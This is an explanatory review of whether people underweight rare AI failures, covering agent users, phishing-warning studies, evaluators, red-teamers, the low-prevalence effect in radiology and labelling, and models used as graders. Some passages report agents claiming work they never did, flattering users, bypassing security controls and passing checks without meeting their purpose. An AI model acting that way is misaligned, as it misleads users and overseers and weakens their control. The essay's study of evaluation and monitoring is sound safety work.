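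The wave could matter for a tester who decides after each answer whether to keep testing, but it matters less for one who reads every answer before making a single decision. If the laboratory pattern held, the first tester's worry would be lowest around three answers after the alarming one and highest around a dozen answers after it. But the experiments found the wave with events that had around a 10% chance of happening and that people saw many times, so it may not appear after a single, much rarer event.

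Both errors could occur in the same team. In the earlier example of 50 testers, the 41 or so who saw no failures would tend to underweight the harm, and the other nine would be most likely to overweight it.

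## Do users of AI systems and automation show the gap?

The most direct evidence comes from a survey of people who regularly hand tasks to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision. People who had experienced a particular failure thought it was less serious than people who had only read about it did. The researchers liken this to the description-experience gap, but they did not measure how users weigh a rare event. None of the experiments below compared people who read the rate of a rare harmful output with people who discovered it through use.

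In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about agents and sorted the complaints into 23 kinds of failure, such as reporting work the agent never did, flattering the user, bypassing a security control or running without making progress. In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users each read realistic scenarios, about 150 words long, for five of these failures. For each failure, they said whether they had experienced it and, if not, whether they found it plausible. They also rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate to an agent again.

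Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who had not but found it plausible, and 64 from people who found it implausible. The table shows how much the ratings of people who had not experienced the failure differed from those of people who had, after adjusting for differences between participants and between kinds of failure.

| View of the failure | Seriousness | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate again |
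|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible, but not experienced | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Implausible | +0.84 | −0.34 | −0.98 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the −0.34.

### Is this the same gap?

The laboratory gap concerns how much weight people give to an outcome's probability, whereas a seriousness rating concerns how bad the outcome is. The survey's scenarios described a failure without saying how often it happens, so no respondent made a decision from description in the strict sense.

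Willingness to delegate is closer to a choice, since it should fall when a failure seems more likely or more serious. But it also depends on how useful the agent is and whether the user knows how to limit the damage. People who had experienced a failure more often proposed practical responses, such as clearer instructions or more checking. Someone who has already solved a problem may have good reason to worry about it less.

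The survey and the laboratory experiments also differ in who was more cautious. The laboratory gap comes largely from people who have not seen the rare event. In the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, people who had seen a bad rare event at least as often as expected were more cautious than people who had seen it less often. In the survey, people who had experienced a failure were less cautious than people who had not. These results are compatible, because laboratory participants who never draw the loss don't know it exists, whereas everyone in the survey had just read about the failure.

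Experience was not randomly assigned, either. People who use agents for low-stakes work may let them run unsupervised, and so experience more failures that do little harm. Two people who reported the same kind of failure may also have had very different incidents in mind, and adjusting for the kind of failure does not remove that difference.

People who gave up on agents after a bad experience are mostly missing from the survey, because Mittal and colleagues deliberately recruited frequent users. In a made-up example, 100 people see an agent fail. Thirty rate the failure 5 for seriousness and stop using agents, while 70 rate it 3 and carry on. The average rating is 3.6, but a survey of those who carried on would give 3.0. That difference of 0.6 is as large as the one Mittal and colleagues found, even though experience changed nobody's opinion. Nobody knows how many users actually quit.

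The survey provides the least evidence about the failures that matter most for safety. Only 5 of 17 raters had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, 4 of 17 had seen one pass a check without achieving its purpose, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information. These three failures account for 10 of the 187 ratings from experience. Most of the other ratings came from people who had experienced more common problems, such as flattery and overconfidence.

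It is still fairly clear that active users who have experienced failures see them as milder. One participant had discarded all the agent's changes and redone the work by hand, yet rated the failure only slightly serious. Mittal and colleagues remark that such ratings do not reflect the work people described. Users may play down failures they have experienced, or redoing the work may not have been much trouble.

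### What users remember and what they notice

Before reading any scenarios, participants described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific experience that counted as one of the failures, and together their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. The scenarios then prompted many more memories, and each kind of failure had happened to at least one participant.

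How often people named a failure unprompted was almost unrelated to how many had experienced it (a rank correlation of −0.06). In the clearest case, flattery, 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The number of complaints on Reddit was also almost unrelated to how many people had experienced a failure (a correlation of 0.03).

This fits the idea that people judge from a few remembered cases, which may not represent their overall experience. But the survey asked for only one memory, and 36 usable answers across 23 categories are too few to detect a moderate relationship. The experience measure also counted how many people had ever encountered a failure, not how often they had encountered it. A user might also see flattery every day without considering it a failure.

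Users may overlook a harmful action, whereas a participant in a laboratory gamble always sees a draw of −32. Mittal and colleagues found that survey respondents expected the more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). People who report having experienced a failure must have noticed it, which may partly explain why they rated failures as easier to spot.

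Missed failures make a user's sample even less informative. If an agent causes harm in 1 task out of 100, a user has about a 37% chance of meeting no harm in 100 tasks. If the user notices only a quarter of the harmful cases, the chance of noticing none rises to

(1 − 0.25 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

The user would then have a clean record to remember even if an agent had already caused harm.

### Described and experienced phishing warnings

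*Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, a 2016 conference abstract by Chen, Proctor and Li, describes an experiment that came closer to the laboratory comparison. Participants tried to identify phishing emails, which pose as trustworthy messages to obtain private information, with the help of an automated detector that made mistakes. The "description" was a statement of the detector's reliability, which some participants read, and the "experience" was feedback on participants' own choices.

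The team also varied the detector's reliability, the difficulty of the emails, and whether the detector tended to raise false alarms or miss real phishing. They asked participants how much they trusted the warnings, and recorded whether participants followed them and how good their decisions were. In another early abstract, Chen, Xiong and colleagues gave a practical reason for the comparison. They noted that most earlier research let people learn a system's reliability by using it. The impression people form this way usually differs from the true figure, which a designer could often just state.

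*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) gives the full results, from two experiments. Feedback improved trust calibration, the match between people's trust and the detector's reliability, in both what participants said and what they did. Stating the detector's reliability raised only the trust they reported. The detector's actual reliability strongly affected performance, although the benefit of a better detector may depend on how hard the task is.

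Reading about reliability and learning it from feedback therefore affected behaviour differently. But this gap is broader than the one for rare events, and Chen and colleagues present it as an extension of the idea from rare events to common ones. Prospect theory does not predict that readers will overweight a common error, so the result cannot confirm or refute the usual explanation.

Participants in the experiment also got better feedback than most users do, because they learned whether each choice had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice may never find out that the answer was dangerous, and will then count it as another good one.

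### Do people take in a stated error rate?

People who are told how accurate an AI is do not always use that information, although the comparison between a doctor and a parent, or an evaluator and a manager, assumes that people use the probabilities they read. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026, *Learning from an Unknown DGP*) showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each one was to be over 21. An AI then advised "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could revise their answers.

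The researchers told 188 of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. These participants also saw its accuracy for each age group beside every piece of advice. The other 189 weren't told how accurate it was. Participants went straight from one photograph to the next, so neither group learned the AI's error rate from feedback.

At the end, participants who had received the figures estimated the AI's accuracy at 68.2% on average, compared with 67.0% among those who had not. The difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups also revised their answers in much the same way. Participants were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the advice and 66.2% after it. The AI was right in 76.3% of cases, and 91% of participants would have done better by always following it.

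This experiment compares stating the error rate with not stating it, rather than with letting people learn it from experience. It still weakens the assumption that readers who learn the failure rate will act on it. However, a 24% error rate is not rare. Mistaking someone's age is also harmless, so people may pay more attention to a stated risk of serious harm.

People may also react more to the presence of a figure than to its size. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 study of deception detection, reports that stating the machine's accuracy increased people's trust in its predictions even when the stated accuracy was only 50%. Also explaining the 50% figure in terms of frequencies made it almost equivalent to showing no accuracy figure. That agrees with the smaller gap Viúdez and colleagues found when experimenters described odds as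 frequencies.

Understanding a system's accuracy figure may not be enough to change behaviour. In an experiment on loan predictions, He and Buijsman explained the system's accuracy with familiar analogies, but participants did not rely on the system appropriately. They think this was probably because participants overestimated their own ability at the task.

Experience can weaken the influence of what people read. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) summarises an experiment in which people trusted a system more when its stated accuracy was high, but the effect shrank once they saw it perform worse. A reassuring safety figure may also lose influence as users gain experience, although if the danger is rare, that experience will usually be reassuring too.

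### How people learn an AI's error rate by using it

People can learn quickly how far to trust an AI when it fails often and they find out at once. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used an AI's reported confidence to judge whether its answers were correct. After each of 50 judgments, they saw whether they had been right. In the group whose AI was overconfident, the accuracy of people's judgments rose from 55% in the first ten to 87% in the last ten.

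The task was harder when high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. Accuracy then rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern well. People seem to have trouble giving up the expectation that confident answers are correct.

The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. If it had been wrong once in 1,000 answers, 95% of participants would have seen no errors. Their fast learning from common errors is therefore no reason to expect users to learn about rare ones.

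In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. These beliefs strongly predicted whether participants accepted the AI's output or acted on their own.

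Suppose a user thinks an AI is right 80% of the time, and is as confident in this as if they had seen it get eight of ten answers right. One wrong answer should lower the estimate to 8/11, or about 73%, but a user who updates half as much as they should would lower it only to about 76%. Ten right answers should instead raise the estimate from 80% to 90%, but the same user would raise it only to 85%. Slow updating therefore weakens the effect of a failure, but also keeps people from reading too much into a run of right answers.

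Trust also carried over from one task to the next. When a participant's belief in the AI's accuracy at the end of a task was 10 points higher, their belief at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. A user who has had months of good help with emails may begin asking about medicines with more trust than the emails justify. The experiment did not involve dangerous answers, but the same habit would lead users to treat success on harmless tasks as evidence about a harm those tasks could never have revealed.

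*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much people would pay to use an AI. The researchers showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

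The last column of the table shows what one use would be worth, on average, if the AI kept failing at the rate participants had seen.

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of one use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More failures led to lower bids, but the bids fell by only $0.06 when the value fell by $0.20. People who had seen one failure in ten bid as if the AI would fail almost half the time, which looks like the opposite of underweighting a rare event. Their bids may also have been low because they had to write the AI's instructions themselves and doubted that they could, or because some people pay less than a gamble is worth to avoid risk. All three averages also lie near the middle of the range of possible bids, where careless or uncertain answers would tend to put them.

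Participants had also seen a summary of the error rate before they bid, so the experiment mixed description with experience. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more than failures on complex ones, because failures on simple diagrams are more surprising. The average bids, $0.23 and $0.25, were not statistically significantly different.

Experience with AI does not necessarily make people better at judging it. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled people with previous AI experience 32.3% of the time and people without it 40.2% of the time. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, experienced people also switched to its answer less often (47.1% against 51.0%). Much of the experienced group's advantage may have come from changing their minds less, whatever the AI suggested.

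### When the error comes and how bad it is

In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, every failure had the same consequences. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) varied how serious an error seemed and when it happened. Its 364 participants imagined working either as military operators looking for security threats or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no mistakes or flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

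Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the error was severe and came last. It was 3.35 when a mild error came last. In the military setting, people who saw a severe error at the end gave ratings about 0.85 points lower than people who saw no error. No such differences were statistically significant in the social media setting.

Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of a late error to recency. This is plausible, but the evidence for timing is weaker than that for severity. None of the significant comparisons they list is between a severe error at the end and a severe error at any other time. When they left out the groups that saw no error, the interaction between severity and timing was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

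The results also show no sign of the wave pattern Horowitz and Plonsky describe, in which sensitivity to a rare event peaks 12 to 15 rounds later. When the error was on the first image, 13 images before the rating, average trust was 3.11, slightly higher than the 3.01 when the error was on the last image. But one trust rating after a single error is a poor test of a pattern found in long series of choices.

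One mistake in 14 images is a rate of 7%, which counts as rare in the laboratory literature. Participants who saw a severe mistake did not ignore it. One wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Laboratory work on extreme outcomes is consistent with this. But the researchers decided who would see the error. In ordinary use, a 1-in-1,000 failure would appear in a set of 14 images only about 1.4% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a rare failure they have seen, but doesn't test how they judge a system whose rare failures they have missed.

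All the errors in Freel and colleagues' study were false alarms. They left out missed threats because people respond to them differently, but a harmful answer that looks helpful is more like a missed threat.

### Users who carry on after a serious failure

Outside experiments, people have reasons to keep using an AI after it makes an error. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Users who felt AI had made them more capable seldom changed their habits after an error, even a consequential one.

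One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who received investment advice containing an invented figure laughed it off, saying "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

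These users had met failures and remembered them well. Their continued use does not show that they underweighted the risk, because a large benefit can justify taking it. Suppose each use of a chatbot is worth $1 and one use in 1,000 causes a loss of $100. The average loss is 10 cents per use, so continuing makes sense. If the rare loss is $5,000, the average rises to $5 per use and the user should stop. A user who continues in both cases may be ignoring the rare loss, but the interviews did not measure the probabilities and sizes of losses needed to tell whether these users were doing so.

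The participants were all daily users, so the study, like the survey of agent users, didn't include people who had stopped after a failure. It is better evidence of why some people stay than of how most people respond to an error. It also gives a reason not to infer underweighting from continued use alone.

### Wrong answers change more minds than right ones

Users don't always give failures too little weight when they learn from experience. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) found that seeing a language model give a wrong answer had a large effect on people's expectations of it. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

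For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to predict responses to 10,000 random pairs. The average predicted chance that someone would revise their estimate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The researchers say these predictions match a pattern in people's actual responses.

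A stronger reaction to wrong answers is not necessarily an overreaction. Suppose someone believes that a model will be right with probability *m*, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from *N* earlier answers to similar questions. Under Bayes' rule, one more answer changes the belief by

(1 − m) / (N + 1) upwards if the answer is right

m / (N + 1) downwards if it is wrong

If *m* is 0.9, a wrong answer should change the belief nine times as much as a right one. A right answer is expected and adds little information, so many people may not bother to change their estimate. The experiment recorded only whether people changed their estimates, so the figures of 0.46 and 0.32 do not show whether the changes were the right size.

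The finding is also compatible with the laboratory gap, because it concerns people who have seen a wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 users each read 100 answers from a model that fails once in 1,000. About 905 of them will see no failure, and each right answer will make them a little more confident. The other 95 or so may react strongly, but that can't make the 905 more careful unless the two groups talk.

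Seeing a model answer one question correctly can also mislead people about how it will answer others. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), the university's account of the same research, reports that participants predicted fairly well whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but made much worse predictions about language models. People apparently expect a model's abilities to be related in the same way as a person's.

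Vafa and colleagues combined the real answers of eight models, all now old, with the beliefs that people would probably form about each model. They scored how well the beliefs matched the answers, and varied the penalty for misplaced trust. GPT-4 scored best when users would rely on any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, but worst when users required 99% confidence, though by a small margin (0.379, against 0.392 for the best model). In one case, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions three football players had swapped into. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a second puzzle with almost identical wording, but it got that one wrong.

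## Does the gap carry over to professional evaluators and red-teamers?

No published study appears to have measured the description-experience gap in people who test AI models for a living. To test for it directly, researchers could ask professional testers whether to approve a model, telling some of them its true rate of harmful answers and having the others read a sample of its answers. Researchers who study testers have had other aims. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), for instance, examines how practitioners identify, categorise and evaluate risks, but not how much weight they give to a rare one.

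Finding enough testers would be hard. If 50% of one group approved the model and 70% of the other did, a study would need about 90 testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gap of 7 points, it would need about 800 in each group.

Any answer about professionals is therefore an inference based on how closely their work resembles the laboratory task and on evidence about other people who look for rare things, such as radiologists.

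### The evaluator's decision

If delaying a release counts as the safe option, laboratory results suggest a gap of about 20 points, compared with 2 to 7 points for a choice between two fallible models. Delay is only loosely comparable to the safe option in a laboratory study, because it has downsides that nobody knows exactly.

Many evaluators also read only a count from an automated judge, such as "3 of 520". This makes them more like the participants in Klingebiel and Zhu's experiment who read descriptions of samples, and whose choices fell between those of the other two groups.

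In a gamble, expected value gives researchers a standard for judging the choice. Kaur derives a comparable standard for release decisions. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. The evaluator should release the model only if

P(unsafe) / P(acceptable) ≤ 1/L

Suppose an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. To justify release, the test must shift the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails once in 100 answers and an acceptable one fails half as often, this takes 915 answers without a failure. If an unsafe model fails once in 10,000 answers, and an acceptable one still half as often, it takes 92,097.

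With this standard, researchers could look for underweighting in professionals without designing a gambling task. They would ask evaluators for their costs and starting beliefs, then record how many clean answers they need to see before approving a model. Someone who holds the beliefs above and approves the model after 520 clean answers either gives the harm too little weight or has other evidence.

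In laboratory studies, people sample from the same gamble that later pays them, but test prompts may differ from the prompts users send. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a benchmark covers only the harms its developers thought of, and reports that harms in a current open model surfaced in non-English prompts that English benchmarks miss. Suppose a model never fails in English but fails in 2% of its answers in another language, which makes up 5% of its use. Users will meet a failure once in 1,000 answers on average, but people who test only in English will never see one, however many answers they read.

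These testers would count as underweighting the harm, but judging the evidence better would not help them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only known risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already understand, and two look for entirely unforeseen risks.

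### What red-teamers learn from hunting for failures

Because red-teamers look for failures, their results don't show how often failures happen. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. They object that nobody then finds out whether a user could act on the content, but stopping at the first failure also distorts any estimate of the failure rate.

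Consider a red-teamer who repeats one prompt until it produces a harmful answer on attempt *N*, and then estimates the rate as 1 in *N*. If the true rate is *p*, the average of such estimates is

−p ln(p) / (1 − p)

At a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, because a few people elicit a failure within the first several attempts and conclude that it is common. A team can avoid this by dividing its total failures by its total attempts, but only if everyone keeps count. In practice, red-teamers also change the prompt after each refusal, so even an accurate count reflects their method more than ordinary use.

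People can also keep expecting a rate they have experienced after being told that it has changed. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, had 48 students play firefighters who removed explosive cylinders from a burning building and left similar harmless ones. Some students trained in buildings with about six explosive cylinders and then worked in buildings with about two. They removed more harmless cylinders than students for whom the number stayed the same, even though the researchers had told them it would fall. A red-teamer who moves on to reviewing ordinary conversations might flag too much at first, even after reading that failures there are rare.

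A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. Kaur's analysis turns on two probabilities: *q₁*, the chance that a red-team campaign finds the harm if the model is unsafe, and *q₀*, the chance that it finds the harm if the model is acceptable. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If *q₁* is 0.9 and *q₀* is 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model has the dangerous ability by nine. If *q₀* is 0.85, the same failure lowers them by only a third, because the method finds something wrong with almost any model. A developer can measure *q₁* by running the campaign against a model known to have the ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Without it, a red-teamer can't soundly judge how reassuring it is to find nothing.

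### Predictions for each role

If the laboratory results carry over, the following should happen when testers judge models with failure rates of roughly 2.5% to 20%, the range covered by the experiments.

| Who decides, and from what | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator who reads a sample of answers and advises on release | Approves the model more often than colleagues who read its true failure rate | Approves it no more often than they do |
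| An evaluator or manager who reads a count of failures in a sample | Approves it at a rate between those two groups | Approves it as rarely as readers of the true rate, or more often than readers of the answers |
| An evaluator who compares two models that both sometimes fail | Chooses much the same after reading answers as after reading rates | A difference of about 20 points |
| A red-teamer who has found a failure | Overestimates how often ordinary users will meet it | Estimates at or below the rate in ordinary use |

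The prediction about red-teamers follows from how they sample, not from the gap itself. The experiments give no indication of how red-teamers would weigh a failure they had looked for and not found.

The predictions are much weaker for rates such as 1 in 2,600, because the gap would then depend mainly on how people treat a tiny stated probability. An evaluator who allows for a known harm that has not appeared in the sample might show no gap, whatever the rate of harm.

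### Professionals who miss rare targets

The closest evidence about professionals concerns a different problem, the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

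Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

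Signal detection theory separates two reasons for such a change. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well people can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence they require before reporting a target. If *H* is the share of targets that people report, *F* is the share of false alarms, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, then

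d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Their criterion works out to 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so they required more evidence when cancer was rare. But their sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (1.37 compared with 1.79). If only the criterion had changed, they would have missed about 23% of the cancers in the clinic instead of 30%. These estimates are rough because there were only 50 cancers, but they suggest that some of the extra misses came from ordinary clinical work and not from rarity.

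Across many experiments, the criterion seems to be the main cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards reporting nothing by 1.80 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Small studies reported larger shifts, so the true average is probably below 1.80. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and few experiments went below 1%.

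Requiring more evidence for a rare event can be sensible. To keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible, a person should report a target only if the evidence for it is stronger than

[(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

When 1% of items are targets and both errors are equally bad, a tester should flag an item only if the evidence is at least 99 times as likely for a target as for a non-target. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, evidence that is equally likely in either case is enough. A tester who overlooks harmful answers may therefore be making an error of judgment or not, depending on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. When thousands of users may receive a dangerous answer, the effort of a second look is probably small compared with the harm of missing it.

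The low-prevalence effect differs from the description-experience gap because it also appears when people are told the odds. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what share of the cells was cancerous and received no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

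The two effects could add up. People may give rare failures too little weight when they judge a model from what they have seen, and the low-prevalence effect means they may also fail to recognise a failure in front of them. Each failure a tester overlooks makes a clean record more likely, as it does when users don't notice an agent's errors.

It is unclear whether people reading text miss rare targets the way people searching images do. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review, describes an experiment closer to evaluators' work. Sawyer and Hancock asked three groups to sort malicious emails from legitimate ones, with a malicious share of 20%, 5% or 1%. Repeating the experiment with evaluators and model answers would test the question directly. If evaluators missed the same share of harmful answers at 1% as at 20%, the low-prevalence effect would not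 apply to their work.

Without feedback, the effect could even reverse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widen a vague category as clear examples become rarer. "Harmful" is a vague category, and people who rate model answers may get little feedback, so they might start to flag milder answers as the serious ones disappear. Their count of harmful answers would then hide an improvement in the model.

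### What reduces the misses

Most attempts to stop people missing rare targets have either failed or made people report more targets whether or not they were there. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only mixing in short bursts of trials where targets were common, with feedback, worked. This also increased false alarms. Reviews disagree about pairs, because Kunar and colleagues list two studies, one by Wolfe's group, in which a second reader did reduce the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting known cancers among the cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

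Kunar and colleagues gave untrained volunteers false feedback as they searched mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Volunteers who believed they were missing about 40% of the cancers missed fewer than a control group did, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped in a search for letters but not in mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses in mammograms. Each condition had 20 people, so the smaller effects need to be replicated. Money may also help, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that the tendency to miss rare targets shrank when those targets earned a higher reward.

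Epping and colleagues tested measures that an organisation could apply to a whole team of raters. They recruited 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, on which participants got feedback, and varied whether 20% or 50% of those were cancerous. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

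With 20% in the feedback images, individuals missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. With 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the images to be labelled had not changed. Combining nine yes-or-no answers by majority still missed 28%. Averaging nine probabilities did better, and adjusting the average did better still. The adjustment changes a probability *p* into *f* according to

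ln[f / (1 − f)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The researchers estimated α and β from the images with known answers. If both were 1, for example, a crowd's average of 35% would become 59%, and the image would count as cancerous. The team got the best results by adjusting each person's answers and then the crowd's average, which cut misses to about 9% with about 3% false alarms. Adjusting only the individual answers raised misses to around 60%.

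Majority voting can backfire when most raters overlook a target. If each of three independent raters has a 30% chance of catching a harmful answer, the chance that at least two catch it is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216

A rule that flags an answer when at least one of the three raters objects would catch 66% of harmful answers. If each rater also objects to 10% of harmless answers, the rule would flag 27% of those, and someone would need time to check the extra flags.

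### People who check AI output

Several recent studies tested professionals on AI output without varying how rare the errors were. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. About a quarter of the ratings they reviewed were wrong, so rarity can't explain why they missed more than half. They often disagreed with a wrong rating but left their own rating unchanged. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

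People may also follow a verdict shown beside what they are judging. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses judged ten intensive-care cases. When the AI's predictions were most misleading, participants did 96% to 120% worse than without them. An evaluator who sees an automated judge's label next to each answer could be misled in the same way.

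*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* found that moderators rated headlines as more accurate if they had seen them before, whether or not the headlines were true. Professional training did not protect them from this common error, which is a reason not to assume that testers are immune to underweighting rare harmful outputs. The study did not measure underweighting, however, so it does not show that testers are prone to it.

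Automated filters do not remove the problem of rarity for the people who review flagged answers. Suppose 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers, it will flag about 109, of which nine are harmful. Only about 8% of the answers the reviewer sees will be harmful, which is still rare enough for the low-prevalence effect.

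### Language models as graders

Language models now do much of the grading, so it matters whether they treat rare events as people do. Horowitz and Plonsky gave two models that are now old, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same repeated choices they gave people. The first task was the gamble described earlier, with a 10% chance of losing 10. The second reversed the payoffs, so the gamble usually lost 1 but won 10 in 10% of rounds, making it slightly better than the safe option. The table shows how often each chose the gamble.

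| Who chose | Rare loss of 10 | Rare win of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini, history in the chat | 85% | 14% |
| Gemini, full record in every prompt | 74% | 16% |
| GPT, history in the chat | 82% | 49% |
| GPT, full record in every prompt | 90% | 33% |

Both models chose as if they underweighted the rare event, even when every prompt included a complete record of past outcomes. In most cases they did so more strongly than people. However, the process behind their choices differed from people's. The models nearly always avoided the gamble right after a rare loss, but this reaction had almost disappeared one round later. A player who always picks whichever option did best in the last round would take the gamble with the rare loss 90% of the time, and GPT took it at the same rate when given the full record. This rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices on average and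 67% of people's. In the chat version of the second task, though, GPT's choices fitted a different rule, staying after a win and switching otherwise.

The result may not apply to graders as developers normally use them. A grader that runs separately on each answer has no earlier outcomes to neglect, so the share of harmful answers it misses should not depend on how rare they are. It also earns nothing from its verdict. Recency could matter for a grader that reads 100 answers in one prompt and gives an overall verdict, or for an agent that monitors a long session. Researchers could test this by moving a single harmful answer from the end of the batch to the middle. If the verdicts stayed the same, the pattern Horowitz and Plonsky found would not carry over.

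*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a task that could be used to study the gap in newer models. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial summaries by another Claude model, planted a wrong figure in some of them, and counted how many figures the reviewer looked up. To test for the gap, an experimenter could set the error rate, tell it to one copy of the reviewer so that it makes a decision from description, let another copy learn the rate from feedback, and compare how many figures each looks up.

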